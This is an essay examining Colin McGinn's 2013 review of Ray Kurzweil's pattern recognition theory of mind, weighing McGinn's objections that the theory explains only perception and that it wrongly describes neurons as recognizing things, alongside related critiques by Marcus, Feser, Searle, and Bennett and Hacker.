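# Colin McGinn's criticism of Ray Kurzweil's "How to Create a Mind"

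## What did Kurzweil say a mind is, and who was reviewing him?

In his book *How to Create a Mind: The Secret of Human Thought Revealed*, published by Viking in November 2012, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil sets out a theory of how people think and a plan for building a machine that thinks in the same way. The philosopher Colin McGinn reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books in March 2013, under the title "Homunculism". He found the theory too narrow to cover the whole mind, and he objected to the language Kurzweil used to describe the brain's cells.

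Kurzweil came to the subject from engineering. Penguin Random House's page for *How to Create a Mind* credits him as principal inventor of the first CCD flatbed scanner, of software that reads print in any typeface, and of a machine that reads aloud to the blind. He also developed commercial speech recognition. According to Scientific American's *On TV, Ray Kurzweil Tells Me How to Build a Brain*, he was 14 when he wrote a paper proposing the idea behind the book, that the human brain is essentially a pattern recognizer. He then wrote a program that found patterns in music and composed new pieces from them. He joined Google as a director of engineering the month after the book appeared. In a passage of his review that Berfrois reprinted as *Mind Out*, McGinn remarked that the theory of mind echoes its author's career as an inventor of word recognition machines. That is a fair observation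 about the theory's origin, but it doesn't settle whether the theory is true.

McGinn, a British philosopher then at the University of Miami, is best known for arguing that human beings may be unable to understand how brains produce consciousness. Jerry Fodor described this position in the London Review of Books in 1991, when he reviewed McGinn's essay collection *The Problem of Consciousness*. On McGinn's account, the link between the brain and experience is natural, but human intelligence is of the wrong kind to find it. Someone could understand how a brain computes, and so how it reasons, and still have no idea why any of this comes with experience. McGinn added a correction in a letter to the same paper, saying that he was a materialist only in the mildest sense, since the properties by which the brain gives rise to consciousness belong to a science radically unlike any that people now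 have. He therefore already believed that humans could not fully explain the mind when he reviewed Kurzweil's book, which promised to reveal the secret of human thought. However, his two main objections in 2013 do not depend on that belief.

### The review of 1999

McGinn had reviewed Kurzweil before. In January 1999 he covered three books on the future of artificial intelligence for The New York Times: Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, *Robot* by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and *When Things Start to Think* by Neil Gershenfeld of M.I.T. McGinn (1999), in *Hello, HAL*, ranked Kurzweil's book the best of the three, saying it gave "the most bits for your buck". A Chinese-language blog post, *書評三本AI 大作(1999年)* (2025), reprints his reasons, which were that Kurzweil's book was more detailed, more thoughtful, more clearly explained and better written than the other two.

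McGinn's praise did not extend to the philosophy. Tech Monitor reported at the time that he faulted all three authors for relying on the Turing test, which a machine passes if people who converse with it cannot tell it from a human being. He regarded the test as an application of behaviorism, the doctrine that psychology should study only outward behavior, which even psychologists had abandoned. He also faulted the authors for assuming that engineers could build a conscious machine while nobody knew how the brain produces consciousness.

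McGinn also endorsed the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese Room," the best-known argument against machine understanding. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for handling Chinese characters, so well that people outside think a native speaker wrote his answers. The man understands nothing of the conversation. Since a computer likewise only follows rules for handling symbols, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

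According to Moravec (1999) in *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999*, McGinn called this argument "devastating". Moravec thought it absurd. He estimated that the man would need perhaps 50,000 years of rote work and billions of scratch notes to produce one second of intelligent conversation. He argued that the understanding would lie in the changing pattern of symbols across those notes, so it would not matter that the man's own brain lacked it. Kurzweil gave Searle a similar answer in a letter to The New York Review of Books that year, saying that the man is only the central processing unit, a small part of the system. That letter concerned Searle's review of an earlier book, not McGinn's 2013 review.

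### The pattern recognition theory of mind

The introduction to *How to Create a Mind* presents the "pattern recognition theory of mind" (PRTM) as an account of the basic algorithm of the neocortex, the thin, wrinkled outer layer of the brain that Kurzweil associates with perception, memory and critical thinking. He argues that one fairly simple mechanism, repeated hundreds of millions of times, accounts for the diversity of human thought. He compares this to the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate image generated by a six-character formula. In his view, the brain looks complicated because people study its details and overlook how often the same design recurs.

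The recurring unit is the pattern recognizer, a group of about 100 neurons. The blog post *125. Kurzweil's Pattern-Recognition Theory of Mind* (2014) gives Kurzweil's arithmetic for the number of recognizers. He estimates that the neocortex has about 500,000 columns of cells, each with about 60,000 neurons. That makes 30 billion neurons, or 300 million recognizers of 100 neurons each.

Kurzweil's standard example is reading the word "APPLE". At the bottom of the hierarchy, some recognizers respond to single strokes, such as the crossbar of a capital A. Each has an output fiber, or axon, that connects to the input fibers, or dendrites, of recognizers one level up. When the crossbar and the two slanting strokes are present, their recognizers fire and make the recognizer for "A" fire. The "A" recognizer sends its output to the recognizers for all words containing an A, so the brain doesn't need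 to store a separate description of the letter for each word. The recognizer for "APPLE" fires when enough of its letters have been recognized in the right order.

A recognizer can fire without a perfect match. It stores a weight for each input, which sets how much that part counts toward the whole, along with the part's expected size and how much that size tends to vary. It uses these settings and the incoming signals to compute the probability that its pattern is present, and it fires if that probability passes a threshold. This is how Kurzweil explains why people can recognize a face in shadow or a word with a letter missing.

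Signals also travel downward. Once A, P, P and L have arrived, the "APPLE" recognizer sends a signal to the "E" recognizer that lowers its threshold, so that even a faint or damaged E is enough to make it fire. Other signals inhibit a recognizer, making it less likely to fire, if the context or the lower-level evidence conflicts with its pattern.

A small calculation, which is an illustration and not Kurzweil's own, shows how strong the effect of context can be. Suppose that the last letter after "APPL" is a smudge. Taken by itself, the smudge fits an F better than an E: a printed F would leave a mark like this with probability 0.6, and a printed E with probability 0.4. The context favors E. Before anyone looks at the smudge, the chance that the next letter is E is 0.95 and the chance that it is F is 0.01. (The remaining 0.04 belongs to letters such as the Y of "APPLY", which the smudge does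 not resemble at all.) Bayes' rule multiplies each letter's fit by its prior chance and divides by the total:

E: (0.4 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.01) = 0.380 / 0.386 ≈ 0.98

The letter is E with a probability of about 98 percent, even though the ink looked more like an F. Ari Schulman, in The American Conservative's *Never Mind Humanity* (2013), contrasts this case with the same smudge after "banan", where the context doesn't make E more likely. If the context made E and F equally likely, F would be the better guess by 60 to 40. Kurzweil describes a lowered threshold, while the calculation uses a prior probability, but in both cases expectation makes up for poor evidence. Expectation can also mislead, because if the printer had really set an F by mistake, the same calculation would still give E as the likelier letter. Proofreaders miss misprints in much this way.

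Kurzweil applies the scheme to much more than reading. Separate hierarchies handle the sight of an apple and the sound of the word, and procedures and actions are patterns too. In a self-interview on the *About The Author* page of the book's website, he places recognizers for irony, beauty and humor near the top of the hierarchy. Memories are lists of patterns made up of other patterns, and the brain stores important ones many times. It may have thousands of entries for a loved one's face, which differ in lighting, angle and expression. On this account, thinking consists of patterns triggering other patterns, without logical order in dreams but with a direction in problem solving.

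Hardly any of this content is present at birth. The infant brain has many possible connections, and experience determines which ones the recognizers use. When no recognizer matches an incoming pattern, the neocortex stores it as a new pattern and links it to the lower-level patterns that compose it. Learning and recognition therefore happen together, and the hierarchy grows from the bottom up, one or at most two levels at a time.

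The theory's boldest claim is that the whole neocortex works the same way. Kurzweil told Fortune magazine that it "all runs the same algorithm", whether a region deals with vision, language or planning. In the interview, published as *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (O'Keefe, 2013), he acknowledged that this goes against the spirit of much neuroscience, which assigns different algorithms to different regions. The claim matters because, if the regions used different methods, an account of how people read letters would explain little about how they plan or joke.

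### The evidence Kurzweil offers

Some of Kurzweil's evidence comes from exercises readers can try themselves. Most people recite the alphabet easily but stumble when they try it backwards, and he infers that memories are sequences with a fixed order. This supports only a small part of his theory, because any memory in which each letter prompts the next would produce the same difficulty, with or without a hierarchy of recognizers. In another exercise, he asks readers to picture someone they have met only once or twice. The image is usually poor, and he concludes that the brain stores no pictures or recordings, only sequences of patterns.

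The anatomical evidence bears more directly on uniformity. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle observed that the neocortex has much the same structure throughout and proposed that it consists of repeated columns. Kurzweil adds findings that its connections form a regular grid. He also points to people blind from birth, in whom the region V1, which normally handles edges and shading, takes on language processing. If one region can do another's work, the two plausibly share a method. This is a reasonable argument for a common and flexible design, but it does not show that the common method is the one Kurzweil describes. Similar tissue might still do different things when its inputs and connections differ.

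Kurzweil's other support comes from engineering. He says the mathematics of the neocortex closely resembles a technique he helped pioneer for speech recognition some two decades earlier. He also cites Watson, the IBM computer that beat the two best players at the quiz game *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Critics called Watson's performance mere statistical analysis. Kurzweil replied that the brain works in a mathematically similar way, so if statistics cannot amount to understanding, humans do not understand anything either. This reply assumes that the PRTM is correct. A working program proves that a method can recognize speech, but showing that the brain uses that method requires separate evidence from biology.

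### The plan for a digital mind

Kurzweil's design for an artificial mind follows from the theory, with a set of hierarchical hidden Markov models at its core. A hidden Markov model is a program that uses signals it can measure to work out the most likely sequence of unseen states, such as using sounds to work out which words someone meant. In a hierarchical version, each state can itself be a whole model. Genetic algorithms would tune the settings by repeatedly generating many variants, keeping those that perform best, then combining and altering them. Kurzweil noted that most existing models of this type had fixed connections, whereas the new system would have to build its own hierarchy, as the brain does.

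The system would then need an education. Kurzweil (2013), in *How to Make a Mind*, an excerpt from the book, proposes starting with networks that can already recognize speech, printed characters and the structures of language. The system would read the same documents repeatedly and gain about one conceptual level with each reading. He also adds modules that human brains lack. A "critical-thinking module" would scan the stored patterns for contradictions and search for ways to resolve them, and another would look for solutions to open questions in unrelated fields. These additions are somewhat at odds with the claim that a single mechanism is enough. Du Castel (2015), in *Pattern activation/recognition theory of mind*, later revised the theory so that checking and organizing are themselves patterns of patterns and need no separate modules.

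Kurzweil expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029, and he expected them to be conscious. He regards consciousness as an emergent property of a complex physical system, arising from the organization of the whole though no single part has it. On this view, a computer that worked like a brain would also be conscious. He grants that no scientific test can settle whether something is conscious, and his own criterion is behavior. Once machines speak convincingly of their experiences, he writes, "they will indeed constitute conscious persons" (quoted by Raymond Tallis in *Delusions of a "besotted technophile"*, Prospect, 2013). On the website for *How to Create a Mind*, he calls the Turing test a valid test of consciousness, a use of the test that McGinn had criticized in 1999. The book mentions McGinn only in passing, and Campbell notes in his review that it leaves out McGinn's basic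 view, that the human brain is incapable of understanding consciousness.

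## Does pattern recognition explain thought in general?

McGinn's first objection is that Kurzweil mistook a theory of perception for a theory of the whole mind. In the review's central passage, which the historian Patrick McCray quotes in *Brain Building*, McGinn writes that pattern recognition "pertains to perception specifically, not to all mental activity". The senses take in stimuli and sort them into kinds, but McGinn says the mind also includes emotion, imagination, reasoning, willing, intending, calculating, talking silently to oneself, pleasure and pain, itches and mood. He thinks it is obviously false that pattern recognition is the key to all of these, and he accuses Kurzweil of "blithely proceeding as if everything mental involves perception".

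Kurzweil appeals to anatomy to extend his account from letters and words to the whole mind. According to McGinn's summary in the Berfrois extract, he reasons that all regions of the neocortex work in the same way, by recognizing patterns, and so one mechanism accounts for the mind. Even if vision and planning share an algorithm, it might be a more general one that looks like recognition only when the input comes from the eyes. The neocortex is also only part of the brain. Kurzweil discusses the older regions separately, so even if the PRTM succeeded completely, it would leave out whatever they contribute.

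Part of the disagreement is over the word "mind". In Scientific American's *Raymond Kurzweil*, Kurzweil says that "the secret to human intelligence is our ability to recognize patterns". Intelligence is narrower than mind, which also includes sensations, such as itches, that require no intelligence. But the book's title and the theory's name both refer to the mind, so McGinn could fairly judge the theory as an account of the whole mind.

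### What recognizers might do besides perceive

Kurzweil argues that pattern recognition extends beyond the senses. He holds that remembering an apple uses the same patterns as seeing one, so recall is the process of perception running without a stimulus. He also holds that the hierarchy continues far above sensory input, up to recognizers for irony and humor. Irony supports his case, because someone who says "lovely weather" in a storm makes the same sounds as someone who says it in sunshine. A listener who catches the irony has noticed that the words do not fit the situation, which no sense organ can detect. Similarly, a logic teacher who spots the same fallacy in an argument about taxes and an argument about ghosts is recognizing a pattern that nobody could see or hear. McGinn's claim that recognition belongs specifically to perception is therefore too strong.

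Several items on McGinn's list could fit the theory. Talking silently to oneself might be the activity of speech-pattern recognizers when nobody is speaking, and picturing an absent friend might work the same way. Imagining something new, such as an apple with wings, is harder to explain because nobody has a stored pattern for it, but a system that has learned patterns can combine them. The program Kurzweil wrote in high school composed new music from patterns it found in Mozart and Chopin. He told Scientific American that the results lacked the composers' genius but might pass for the work of a student of Chopin's. The program shows that combining patterns can produce something new, but not that people imagine things this way.

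Mental arithmetic can test how much the theory explains. To multiply 47 by 6, a person recalls that 6 times 7 is 42, keeps the 2 and carries the 4, recalls that 6 times 4 is 24, adds the 4 to get 28, and answers 282. Recognition can supply the remembered facts. Kurzweil also counts procedures as patterns, so the familiar routine could trigger each step in turn. But he does not explain how the brain holds on to the 4, which matters only for this sum, while it works on something else. Reasoning raises the same difficulty whenever a person has to keep an assumption in mind and see what follows from it. Kurzweil could perhaps extend the theory to cover these cases, but his account of reading words does not show how.

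Pattern recognition alone does not explain willing and intending. Kurzweil treats actions as stored patterns, which may explain how a person knows how to fill a glass. But a thirsty person and one who has just drunk both have that pattern and both recognize the tap, and only the thirsty one wants water. The theory also needs to explain where wants come from.

Pattern recognition explains least about pain, itches and moods. Recognizing damage to the body would explain why people pull their hands off a hot stove and avoid it afterwards, but not why the burn hurts, since a device could detect damage and withdraw without feeling anything. Calling pain a kind of recognition, as a defender might, therefore leaves the feeling unexplained. Moods have no obvious pattern to recognize, because someone can wake up gloomy about nothing in particular.

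Kurzweil told O'Keefe that emotion is not peripheral to intelligence, and that people are still better than computers at being funny, being sexy and "expressing love in a convincing way". However, these are all skills that an observer can judge. McGinn was asking about the feeling itself, which an actor can lack while expressing love convincingly.

### An old idea with little testing behind it

Four months before McGinn's criticism, the psychologist Gary Marcus called the theory generic in a New Yorker article, *Ray Kurzweil's Dubious New Theory of Mind* (Marcus, 2012). He argued that almost anything a creature does can be described as hierarchical pattern recognition, which is why the idea has been around since the late 1950s. Rodents presumably recognize patterns in this way too, yet they do not talk. The theory also does not explain why people struggle with self-control, or why they leave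 tips in restaurants in towns they will never visit again. McGinn thought the theory covered too little, but Marcus's complaint is in some ways more damaging, because anyone who answers McGinn by stretching "pattern recognition" to fit every mental act ends up with a theory that predicts nothing in particular.

Marcus also denied that the theory was new. He traced it to the neocognitron, a textbook model of vision from 1980, and found it even closer to a system that the entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins had proposed several years before Kurzweil's book. Kurzweil said his theory differed from Hawkins's most importantly in its settings for the size of each input and for how much that size varies. An unoriginal theory can still be true, so it matters more that Kurzweil never built a program that implemented the theory and compared its behavior with that of people. Marcus noted that Kurzweil's psychological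 evidence was nine pages of thought experiments that cited no psychologist. The book's treatment of emotion was also thin. It linked emotion and moral judgment to spindle cells, an unusual kind of neuron, with very little direct evidence. If emotion does depend on a special kind of cell, that fits poorly with the idea of one uniform mechanism.

Finally, Marcus argued that machines of this type performed badly. In 2012 Google ran a pattern recognizer on 16,000 processor cores and fed it ten million YouTube videos, from which it learned by itself to recognize cats and faces. On a larger test with 20,000 categories, it was right 15.8 percent of the time, which Marcus called dismal, although that is about 3,000 times better than random guessing. He added that Watson, Kurzweil's favorite example, combined statistics with many other methods, some from symbolic logic.

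The neuroscientist Christof Koch, then chief scientific officer of the Allen Institute for Brain Science, reviewed the book in Science in February 2013. According to McCray, he praised Kurzweil's command of artificial intelligence but found his knowledge of neuroscience "simply inadequate to the task at hand". Koch dismissed as "complete bosh" the claim that AI models would soon reveal how the brain's 100 billion neurons work. Kurzweil's case for generality depends on what the neurons are doing, so Koch's criticism weakens it even without addressing itches or moods.

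### Recognizing triangles and understanding them

The philosopher Edward Feser doubted that recognizers could produce even abstract thought. His April 2013 review in First Things, *Kurzweil's Phantasms*, uses a distinction from Aristotle and Aquinas between phantasms and concepts. A phantasm is a mental image, such as a picture of a triangle. The pictured triangle has to be equilateral, isosceles or scalene, so it always has features that some triangles lack, but the concept of a triangle applies to every triangle. Feser holds that Kurzweil's recognizers never get beyond phantasms and so never produce genuine thought.

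The comparison with images is doubtful, because a recognizer does not have to resemble what it recognizes. A recognizer that fires for any closed figure with three straight sides would respond to a scalene triangle as readily as to an equilateral one, so it would have the generality that Feser says an image must lack.

His other argument is harder to answer. Suppose a module fires at the word PEAR. Feser asks whether it represents pears, the word "pear", or any set of shapes that looks like the word, and argues that nothing in the module settles which. One could reply that the module's causes and effects settle it, since it might connect to modules for the taste and sight of the fruit. Feser answers that the same question applies to those modules, because any system of material processes allows more than one interpretation.

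If that argument works, it refutes every theory on which thinking is something the brain does, not just the PRTM. Feser accepts this because he believes that abstract thought is not a material process. He notes that some materialists conclude instead that human thoughts have no definite content either, a position he finds barely coherent. Readers who think that brains can think about pears will expect the argument to fail somewhere, and it could then fail for recognizers too. Feser is also willing to treat sensation and imagination as brain processes, though of the items on McGinn's list, sensations such as pain are the ones the PRTM is least likely to explain.

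### What later AI adds

AI has since provided much better evidence about reasoning than anyone had in 2013. Kurzweil's design relied on hidden Markov models and genetic algorithms, which had worked well for him in speech recognition. He was unimpressed by neural networks, programs in which many simple units adjust the strength of their connections during training, but neural networks are what succeeded. In *Unconscious by default*, the cognitive scientist Steve Fleming (2026) wrote at the start of December that AI had made "staggering" advances in mathematics over the previous few weeks, and that AI models have developed capacities that only a few years ago people firmly associated with the human mind.

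Learned systems can evidently do the work of reasoning and calculation, which weakens McGinn's case that the theory cannot explain either. Marcus's 2012 verdict that hierarchical pattern recognizers "still stink" no longer holds either. How much credit Kurzweil deserves depends on how broadly one defines "pattern recognition". A model that writes a proof has to produce new steps and drop the ones that fail, which is much more than classifying an input. If that counts as pattern recognition, so does nearly anything a trained system does, and the complaint that the theory is generic applies again.

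These advances in mathematics are poor evidence about how human brains work. Kurzweil argued, in a sentence that Marcus quotes, that the AI systems would not work so well unless there were "an essential mathematical equivalence" between the biology and the attempts to imitate it. But a machine can get the same results as a person by a different method. A pocket calculator multiplies correctly, but it does not recall the multiplication table as a person does. Kurzweil's argument would now also count against his own choice of mathematics, because the most successful systems are of the kind he passed over.

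Success in mathematics is no better evidence of feeling. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, uses the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between access consciousness, which is information being available to many parts of a mind at once, and phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to have an experience. Masley argues that thinking and understanding mostly do not depend on consciousness, and that current models can replicate the kinds of access they do require. He does not argue that the models have phenomenal consciousness, which is what pain and itches involve. Seth, Block and Tononi (2026), in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, hold that intelligence alone is not enough for subjective experience. Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, goes further, arguing that consciousness is more likely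 a property of life than of computation. Fleming thinks flat assertions in either direction are dubious. None of these writers treats skill at reasoning as proof of experience, and Kurzweil would need such proof to extend his theory to the rest of McGinn's list.

Kurzweil has kept to his forecasts. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly given 2029 as the date for human-level AI, and he says that by 2045 people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with it. In a passage from his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, quoted in The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*, he makes what he expects by 2045 conditional on whether people can meet the "scientific, ethical, social, and political challenges" involved. McGinn opened a September 2026 blog post by deploring overconfident predictions and recommending conditional ones, and went on to predict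 that AI is likely to spark an arms race between nation states, particularly China and America.

### Accelerating returns and Wittgenstein

In 2013, McGinn accused Kurzweil of overconfident prediction, though this was one of his lesser charges. Kurzweil bases the dates in his predictions on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that technology improves exponentially. He modeled it on Moore's law, the observation that the number of circuits on a chip doubles about every two years. McGinn replied that this is just a fortunate historical fact about the twentieth century, not a law. A law of nature supports predictions about cases nobody has observed, while a trend sums up the past and can stop. For example, aircraft got faster for decades, but the speed record for jets dates from 1976.

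The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, grants that exponential trends can persist for a while in isolated areas, as Moore's law did. He then works out what would follow if technological change as a whole kept accelerating. After the fifteenth cycle, about 27 years ahead, a doubling would take 0.00084 years, or roughly eight hours, and all the technological change of the twentieth century would fit into that time. The result comes from making each cycle half as long as the one before. With a first cycle of 14 years, which comes close to Bess's figures, even an endless series of cycles adds up to only 28 years:

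14 + 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … = 28

The acceleration must break down eventually, and the formula can't be used to predict when. McGinn is right that such a trend is not a law. Kurzweil's forecasts could still come true, since the trend may last long enough to fulfill them, and the pace of AI has made his date of 2029 look much less eccentric than it did when McGinn wrote.

McGinn also said that Kurzweil was out of his depth in writing about the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. When a correspondent took the remark to be about consciousness, McGinn corrected him in The New York Review of Books and added that everyone is out of their depth on consciousness. Raymond Tallis made a broader complaint in Prospect, blaming some of the book's confusion on Kurzweil's "lackadaisical engagement" with the past 50 years of philosophy of mind. McGinn's criticism about Wittgenstein does little to weaken Kurzweil's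 pattern recognition theory of mind, which does not depend on Wittgenstein's work.

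## Why did McGinn say that neurons recognize nothing?

McGinn's other main objection concerns what Kurzweil claims neurons do, so it would stand even if pattern recognition explained all of thought. In chapter 3 of *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil writes that a recognizer that fires is "shouting the name of the pattern", and the message he gives it begins "Hey guys, I just saw". In his account, after A, P, P and L, the recognizer for "APPLE" tells the one for E to "be on the lookout". He describes neurons that have not yet fired as "considering the possibility of firing". McGinn objected that neurons fire when certain stimuli reach them, but do not see, shout or consider anything. He chose the title "Homunculism", from the Latin for "little man", because he thought Kurzweil was describing brain cells as if they were small people.

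Kurzweil plainly did not mean all of this literally, and he softens some of it with "in effect" and "basically". If McGinn had objected only to the shouting, he would have been complaining about style. But Kurzweil also writes, without softening, that neurons recognize and predict and that the brain processes information, and McGinn meant to reject these words too.

McGinn made the same complaint about "sober neuroscience textbooks", which routinely describe bits of the brain as processing information, sending signals and receiving messages. Piippo (2013) reprinted the passage in *Neuroscience and the Homunculus Fallacy*. McGinn answers that the brain is a collection of cells, like the liver or the heart. He argues that scientists have observed chemicals in the brain but have not observed information passing through it in the same way, so the talk of information is purely theoretical. This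 proves little by itself, since a theoretical description can be true. Chemists used atoms to explain why elements combine in fixed proportions long before anyone had observed an atom.

### The argument step by step

McGinn's main argument runs as follows:

1. Only a conscious subject, meaning a being that has experiences, literally recognizes things or has information about them.
2. Activity in the brain causes and enables these acts. People can read a word because of what their neurons do.
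3. A cause need not share the properties of its effect.
4. So the fact that a person recognizes a word does not imply that the person's neurons recognize it.
5. Neurons are not conscious subjects, so they do not literally recognize anything or inform one another of anything.

McGinn is right that a cause need not share the properties of its effect. Onions make cooks cry, for example, but do not cry themselves. But some causes do share those properties, as when a hot stove heats a pan, so this point alone cannot show that neurons recognize nothing. The conclusion depends on the premise that only conscious subjects recognize things, which McGinn treats as part of what "recognize" means. Anyone who says that a supermarket scanner recognizes bar codes will want to know why that isn't recognition.

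McGinn answers that such uses are borrowed, and he draws a comparison that McCray quotes. People say that telephone lines convey information because conscious subjects at either end are exchanging it, though the wire itself carries only a changing current. Similarly, McGinn thinks, people describe neurons as sending signals because neurons are part of the machinery that lets a person know things.

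The telephone comparison shows how people can come to apply a mental word to a wire, but it fits the brain imperfectly. A telephone line connects a speaker to a listener, whereas a neuron's output fiber leads to other cells. Knowing anything also requires neurons but not a telephone. McGinn can admit both differences because he already holds that the mind depends on the brain, but they mean that the comparison illustrates his view without proving it.

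In his May 2013 reply to a letter in The New York Review of Books, McGinn allows some loose use of mental words for brain activity. Someone may say that the neural correlate of a thought about London, meaning the brain activity that accompanies the thought, is thinking about London, as long as that is shorthand for saying that it accompanies the person's thought. He finds no excuse for using mental words for neural activity that accompanies no mental act.

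This distinction divides Kurzweil's recognizers into two groups. When a reader recognizes the word "APPLE", McGinn could accept "the word recognizer has recognized it" as shorthand for what the reader did. But practiced readers do not notice the crossbar of the A. Unless unnoticed recognition also counts as something the reader does, the crossbar recognizer corresponds to no mental act and recognizes nothing even in the loose sense. The same would be true of many lower-level recognizers in Kurzweil's hierarchy.

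### Where the objection comes from

The philosopher Anthony Kenny named the homunculus fallacy in 1971, defining it as "the reckless application of human-being predicates to insufficiently human-like objects". He acknowledged that misapplying a word is not strictly a fallacy, because it is not an argument, but said it leads to one when someone reasons that whatever is true of a human being is true of that person's brain. Keil quotes both the definition and the qualification in *Homunkulismus in den Kognitionswissenschaften*, a German essay on homunculi in cognitive science.

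Keil doubts that anyone reasons this way. Cars roll, but nobody concludes that their fuel tanks roll. He suspects that the temptation arises because researchers who want to explain mental abilities by natural processes still find mental vocabulary too useful to give up, so they use it again for the parts of the person.

Describing parts of the brain as if they were people can cause mistakes. In the early seventeenth century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler asked why people see things upright when the image on the retina is upside down. He first guessed that a second lens inside the eye turned the image back over. As Keil points out, the puzzle arises only if somebody inside the head is looking at the retina. Nobody is, so nothing needs to turn the image over. Kurzweil describes neurons as shouting, but this does not lead him to ask who hears them, because he also describes the fibers that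 carry the signal to the next recognizers.

In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), the neuroscientist Bennett and the philosopher Hacker credit Kenny and develop the objection into what they call the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. They define it as ascribing to a part of an animal something that makes sense only of the whole animal. For example, the whole aeroplane flies, not its engines, and the student wakes up and follows the lecture, not the student's brain. They find the same idea in Aristotle, who thought it better to say that a man learns or thinks with his soul than that his soul learns or thinks.

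McGinn ties recognition to consciousness, whereas Bennett and Hacker tie psychological words to behavior. A little girl who thinks the cat is under the sofa can toddle over, look, and be puzzled when there is no cat. No part of her brain can do any of that, so Bennett and Hacker conclude that it makes no sense to say a part of her brain believes anything. McGinn makes the milder claim that such statements are false.

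Bennett and Hacker also admit that some mental words apply to parts of an animal, because a leg can hurt and a head can itch. A critic therefore has to show, for each word, that it applies only to the whole animal. For seeing, they point out that the whole animal moves closer to get a better view or peers under a hedge. They argue separately about information that a code requires people who agree on its conventions, and neurons have not agreed on any. A scientist can work out a tree's history from its trunk, although nobody encoded the history there, and they think scientists learn things from brains in the same way.

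John Searle argued in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, that computation is observer-relative, meaning that a thing computes only because someone uses or interprets it in a certain way. Engineers may let 4 volts stand for one binary digit and 7 volts for the other, but nothing in the voltages makes them digits. A heart, by contrast, pumps blood however anyone describes it. Searle said that under the textbook definition of computation, taken literally, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in it matched the program's structure. He granted that a stricter definition might exclude the wall, but he thought the digits would still depend on an interpreter.

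Searle's argument affects only part of what Kurzweil says about a recognizer. In the summary of his theory that Wadhawan (2014) quotes, Kurzweil writes that each module "computes the probability" that its pattern is present. If Searle is right, a quantity in the cells is a probability only if someone interprets it as one. But Kurzweil also describes axons activating and thresholds dropping, which are physical events, like pumping.

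The year after his own review, McGinn (2014) wrote a letter to The New York Review of Books praising Searle for an essay it had published on information and computing. McGinn thought the essay showed that an enormous amount of contemporary talk about both rests on a confusion between information that exists independently of any observer and information that an observer projects onto a thing. His telephone comparison fits this distinction. The callers have information whether or not anyone is observing them, while the wire has it only because people use it to talk.

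However, the critics disagree about whether a brain can be conscious. Bennett and Hacker deny that consciousness is a property of the brain, and they report that Searle insists it is. If Searle is right, a whole brain could be a conscious subject, and so might literally recognize a word even though none of its neurons does. Searle's distinction alone therefore does not establish McGinn's claim that the brain does not understand, read or think.

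### False words or a circular explanation?

The word "homunculism" can express two complaints. One is that Kurzweil's words are literally false, because neurons do not recognize things. The other is that his explanation is circular, because he explains how people recognize letters by saying that they have smaller recognizers inside them, and how those recognize anything still has to be explained. A writer can make either mistake without the other. A biologist who calls genes selfish says something false, but the explanation may still hold without the word. A sleeping pill does have the power to cause sleep, but saying so does not explain why people who take it fall asleep.

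McGinn argued mainly that such words are false of neurons. Keil thinks critics would do better to argue that the explanation is circular, since they can then leave open which words apply only to whole persons. On his view, an explanation of an ability cannot end with a part of the system that has the same ability. *The fallacy of the homuncular fallacy* (2018) describes the usual way to avoid this, which is to posit "progressively 'stupider' capacities" until the last ones require no intelligence. The paper argues, however, that breaking this rule is no fallacy, and that modern homunculi (little men in the head) play no role in explanations. According to the blog Conscious Entities (2013), the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended homunculi on these terms, provided that the simplest do only what a neuron or similar structure could.

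The name "pattern recognizer" invites the charge of circularity. One way to test this charge is to describe Kurzweil's recognizer for the letter E using only firing, weights and thresholds, with numbers chosen for illustration.

A hypothetical group of cells, unit E, has four inputs. The input for the vertical line has a weight of 4, and the inputs for the top, middle and bottom bars each have a weight of 2. Each input is active when the cells for its stroke fire. Unit E fires if the weights of its active inputs add up to at least 8.

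- Clean E: 4 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 10, so unit E fires.
- Smudge that hides two bars: 4 + 2 = 6, so unit E does not fire.
- Same smudge after "APPL": the unit for the whole word, with four of its five inputs active, sends down a signal that lowers unit E's threshold from 8 to 5. The total is still 6, so unit E fires.

An inhibitory signal would raise the threshold instead. The settings for size help a recognizer tell the long vowel of "steep" from the short one of "step". They would make the arithmetic more complicated, but they wouldn't add a mental act.

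This description explains why a smudge that would not normally pass for an E does so after "APPL", without anything in it seeing, expecting or shouting, so the explanation is not circular. It also does not need a series of ever simpler little men, because the unit for "APPLE" is no cleverer than unit E and is the same sort of unit with different inputs. McGinn's own summary of the theory, in the extract on Berfrois, describes recognition partly in these terms, as neurons firing with weighted features and lowered thresholds.

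The restatement loses little clarity. Kurzweil defends describing complex systems at a convenient level, and he quotes Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, on the folly of explaining a program by the electromagnetic equations of the machine that runs it. But firing, weights and thresholds are far above the level of those equations, and readers can follow them easily.

Mistakes are harder to restate. "Recognize" implies success, since nobody can recognize an E that isn't there. If the printer had set an F and the smudge made unit E fire, Kurzweil would say that the letter was misrecognized. In the restated version, unit E fired because its inputs passed the threshold, just as they would have for a real E. Calling that a mistake requires mentioning what the unit is for, or a reader who wanted to know which letter was on the page. Kurzweil himself writes that "we" often misrecognize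 people and words when the threshold for an expected pattern is too low.

The restatement also leaves out awareness. A reader who recognizes an E normally experiences seeing it, and someone could follow every step of the arithmetic without learning why that experience occurs. A mail-sorting machine could use the same weights and thresholds, but few people would think it experienced the letters. Kurzweil therefore needs a further argument to get from the mechanism to conscious recognition, though firing neurons may still be sufficient for experience.

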